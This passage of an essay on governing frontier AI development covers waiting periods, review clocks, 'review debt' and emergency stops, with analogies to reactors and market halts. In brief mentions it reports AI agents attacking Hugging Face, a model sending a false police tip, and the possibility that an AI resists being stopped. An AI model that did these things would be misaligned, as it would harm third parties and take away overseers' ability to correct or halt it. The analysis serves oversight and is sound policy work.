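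A wait would not slow the acceleration if work that doesn't need the new model is enough to sustain it, just as late neutrons stop limiting how fast a reactor's power grows once the excess passes 0.65 percent. Developers can keep using the previous model during the wait. They might also release many small improvements that each fall below the threshold, since the rule applies only to "significantly greater" capabilities.

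### How much time pacing buys

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated the effects with its own model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives these median delays:

| Measure | What it postpones | By about |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delayed six weeks | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait throughout the takeoff | Full automation of AI research | 2 weeks |
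| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait for every improvement | Full automation of AI research | 2 months |
| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |

The six-week delay gains so little time because Anthropic's research continues while the training run waits. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay's effect, and all of these medians come from wide distributions. The last two rows are also based on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement.

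Amodei said, however, that the six weeks were for protecting the model's files from theft and improving its alignment, so the delay could be worthwhile even if it postpones dangerous capabilities by only days. Whether it was worthwhile depends on how much security and alignment have improved by January. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

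Lifland supports waiting periods but wants longer ones. He doubts that developers are only a year or two from knowing how to align a superintelligent system with high confidence, and thinks this will take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he concludes that a slowdown needs an international agreement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to Anthropic's wider strategy of leading the race so that others copy its safety standards. He considers those standards far too low to justify the racing this strategy encourages.

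David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argues, as VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, particularly if they sell a single family of models, but companies that make many small custom models can't.

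The charge applies to some parts of the plan more than others. Mandatory risk assessments, audits and resident evaluators cost a small developer about as much as a large one, unless the law exempts small developers. A waiting period for the most capable new models mainly slows whoever is ahead. VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially those that users can download and alter.

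Sacks had already proposed an alternative in September. According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, he told the laboratories to slow down if they wanted to, without asking for anything in return, and to rely on product liability instead of a system of approvals. Liability has the advantage that no official has to judge a model before release, and the prospect of paying damages can make a company more careful. But a court acts only after the harm, often years later, and no company can pay damages greater than its own worth. Amodei wants regulation in addition to liability, and Mowshowitz agrees.

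A laboratory that follows the advice to slow down alone also faces the problem that the July signatories described. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the laboratories' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, although all would do better if everyone cooperated. At the end of September the laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House. VandeHei and Allen write that by 2 December there were still no new laws and no real enforcement.

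### Holding the next step until the last is checked

A waiting period ends after a set number of days, whether or not anyone has finished checking the model. The alternative is to start the next step only when the checking is finished. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose publishing two clocks, time to build and time to check, which would mainly be useful for making such a rule possible.

The building clock runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The checking clock measures how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a review. The reviewers decide what the review will cover before they start, much as medical researchers define success before a trial. They have to report what the system can now do, what people can no longer trust it with, and what remains unexplained. Rosenbacke and colleagues chose "time to check" over "time to understand" because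 reviewers can finish a review with defined contents but may never fully understand the system.

Rosenbacke and colleagues call the comparison between checking time and building time a warning indicator, "not a natural threshold", and reject the idea that control is lost once checking takes longer. No principle requires a review to be shorter than the training run, and a review's length does not determine its quality. A laboratory that builds a model in two months, checks it for four and waits for the result is in a better position than one that builds for six months, checks for two and ignores what the reviewers find.

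They think review debt matters more. This is the stock of important uncertainties, incidents and changes in capability that nobody has properly assessed before the developer trains or deploys the next generation. The debt is harmless if the open questions concern only the old model, but it can grow out of control if they carry over to the next one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each generation raises 10 new questions, that reviewers can settle 12 per generation, and that each question left open leads to 1.5 open questions in the next. A debt of D then becomes 1.5D − 2. A debt of 3 disappears within four generations, while a debt of 6 reaches 14 after four generations and keeps growing, although the reviewers work at the same speed in both cases. In this example, the debt is recoverable only if it starts below 4.

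A laboratory that starts the next generation only when its debt is below 4 can never cross that edge, however slow its reviewers are. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want each laboratory to publish, along with the clocks, a rule stating what it must complete before the next step. The rule might require it to finish certain evaluations, review serious incidents, and either resolve or explicitly accept each known uncertainty. Like any pause between generations, such a rule does nothing about faults that spread among systems already in use.

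The difficulty with such holds is deciding when a check is complete. In 2024 a group of international scientists called for a similar hold, under which no AI system would improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), which grew out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants, notes that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. In a November memo described by VandeHei and Allen, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Laboratories would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold, but there is no agreement yet on what would count as proof.

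Lifland doubts that rules of this kind can be relied on yet. He would rather cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research than block models until their safety catches up with their capabilities. Inspectors can count computing power, but he thinks that, with risk assessment in its current state, disputes over whether a model is safe enough to proceed are unavoidable. He still wants governments to have the power to block a model, because he trusts the companies' own judgment less.

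Rosenbacke and colleagues also expect companies to manipulate the clocks. A laboratory could start its building clock late, or define the review so narrowly that it misses the hard questions. So they want an outside supervisor to keep both clocks, audit a sample of decisions and publish every exception. Publishing places little burden on a laboratory, but a rule that binds only the first laboratory to adopt it gives the others an advantage. They would therefore leave binding consequences to a contract among the laboratories, and eventually to law.

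### Stopping the system

Stopping a system is the last resort, and it has different requirements from steady control. Nuclear reactors shut down and stock exchanges halt trading automatically at limits that people set beforehand, so nobody has to decide during the emergency. In the United States, a 7 percent fall in the S&P 500 index in one day normally stops all trading for 15 minutes, and a 20 percent fall ends it for the day.

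A controller that tracks a fault has to keep getting good measurements and making corrections of roughly the right size. A stop only has to act once and be large enough, so it can tolerate longer delays if it is triggered early. If a fault grows exponentially at rate p and the stop takes effect a time d after the trigger, the trigger must be set no higher than X e^(−pd) to keep the fault below a limit X.

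Suppose a fault must never affect more than 20 percent of a system's behaviour, and auditors can reliably detect it once it affects 1 percent. The fault can double 4.3 times between those levels. If it doubles every three months, people have 13 months to act, whereas a proportional controller would fail at a delay of 4.3 months. Every extra three months of delay halves the highest fault level at which a correction can safely be triggered. A trigger below 1 percent is useless in this example, because auditors could not reliably tell the fault from noise.

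An early trigger also causes more false alarms, and it can change people's behaviour before it fires. China introduced a market-wide trading halt in January 2016 and suspended it the same week, after it stopped trading on two of its first four days. Many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before a halt could stop them. An AI company that knew a trigger was near might likewise hurry to finish a training run, or skip the test that would set it off.

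Stopping a system also works only if the system has a state that is safe without control. The X-29 had no such state in flight, so losing its controller would have been fatal. A reactor that has shut down is safe only if cooling continues, because fission fragments in the fuel still produce heat equal to about 7 percent of full power just after the reaction stops. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, the running reactors shut down correctly when the earthquake struck, but three cores melted after the tsunami cut off the power for cooling.

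AI training has a fairly good safe state, because a paused training run harms nobody directly. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused parts of its work on new frontier models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Systems already in use are harder to stop. If a hospital or a bank depends on one, switching it off is safe only if staff can do the work another way, and they lose that ability unless they practise.

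Someone must also be willing and able to use the stop. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that outside evaluators of AI companies could inspect and warn but not halt anything, and that no laboratory had said who outside it had the power to do so. They propose a supervisor who can block any action on a short, published list, such as starting a training run above a certain size or letting agents work outside a closed test environment. This person would not report to the chief executive, and the laboratory could not dismiss them. They consider a stop unproven if nobody has ever used or tested it.

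Their example from banking is Credit Suisse. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers and had worried about the bank for years, but it had not used its strongest powers when the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. Amodei's proposal would give the US government the power to block both the release and the internal use of a dangerous model, but it would not ensure that the government was willing to use that power.

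A stop could still fail in several ways. People can disable it beforehand, as Chernobyl's operators did with some of the reactor's automatic shutdowns. People may not notice the fault that should trigger it, as in the 72 days before Anthropic learned of its model's false police tip. An AI system might also resist being stopped. Anthropic's published rules for its models forbid this, and Microsoft has drafted similar rules, but such rules don't settle who decides to use the stop.

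Competition is the most contested obstacle. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If the negotiations failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing to them. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and the world would lose its benefits. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but he doesn't say what evidence would persuade it.

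Once a developer has published a model's files for anyone to download, no one can recall them. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that their supervisor would then have no company to operate within, and they leave it to the developers of open models to say who could check them instead.
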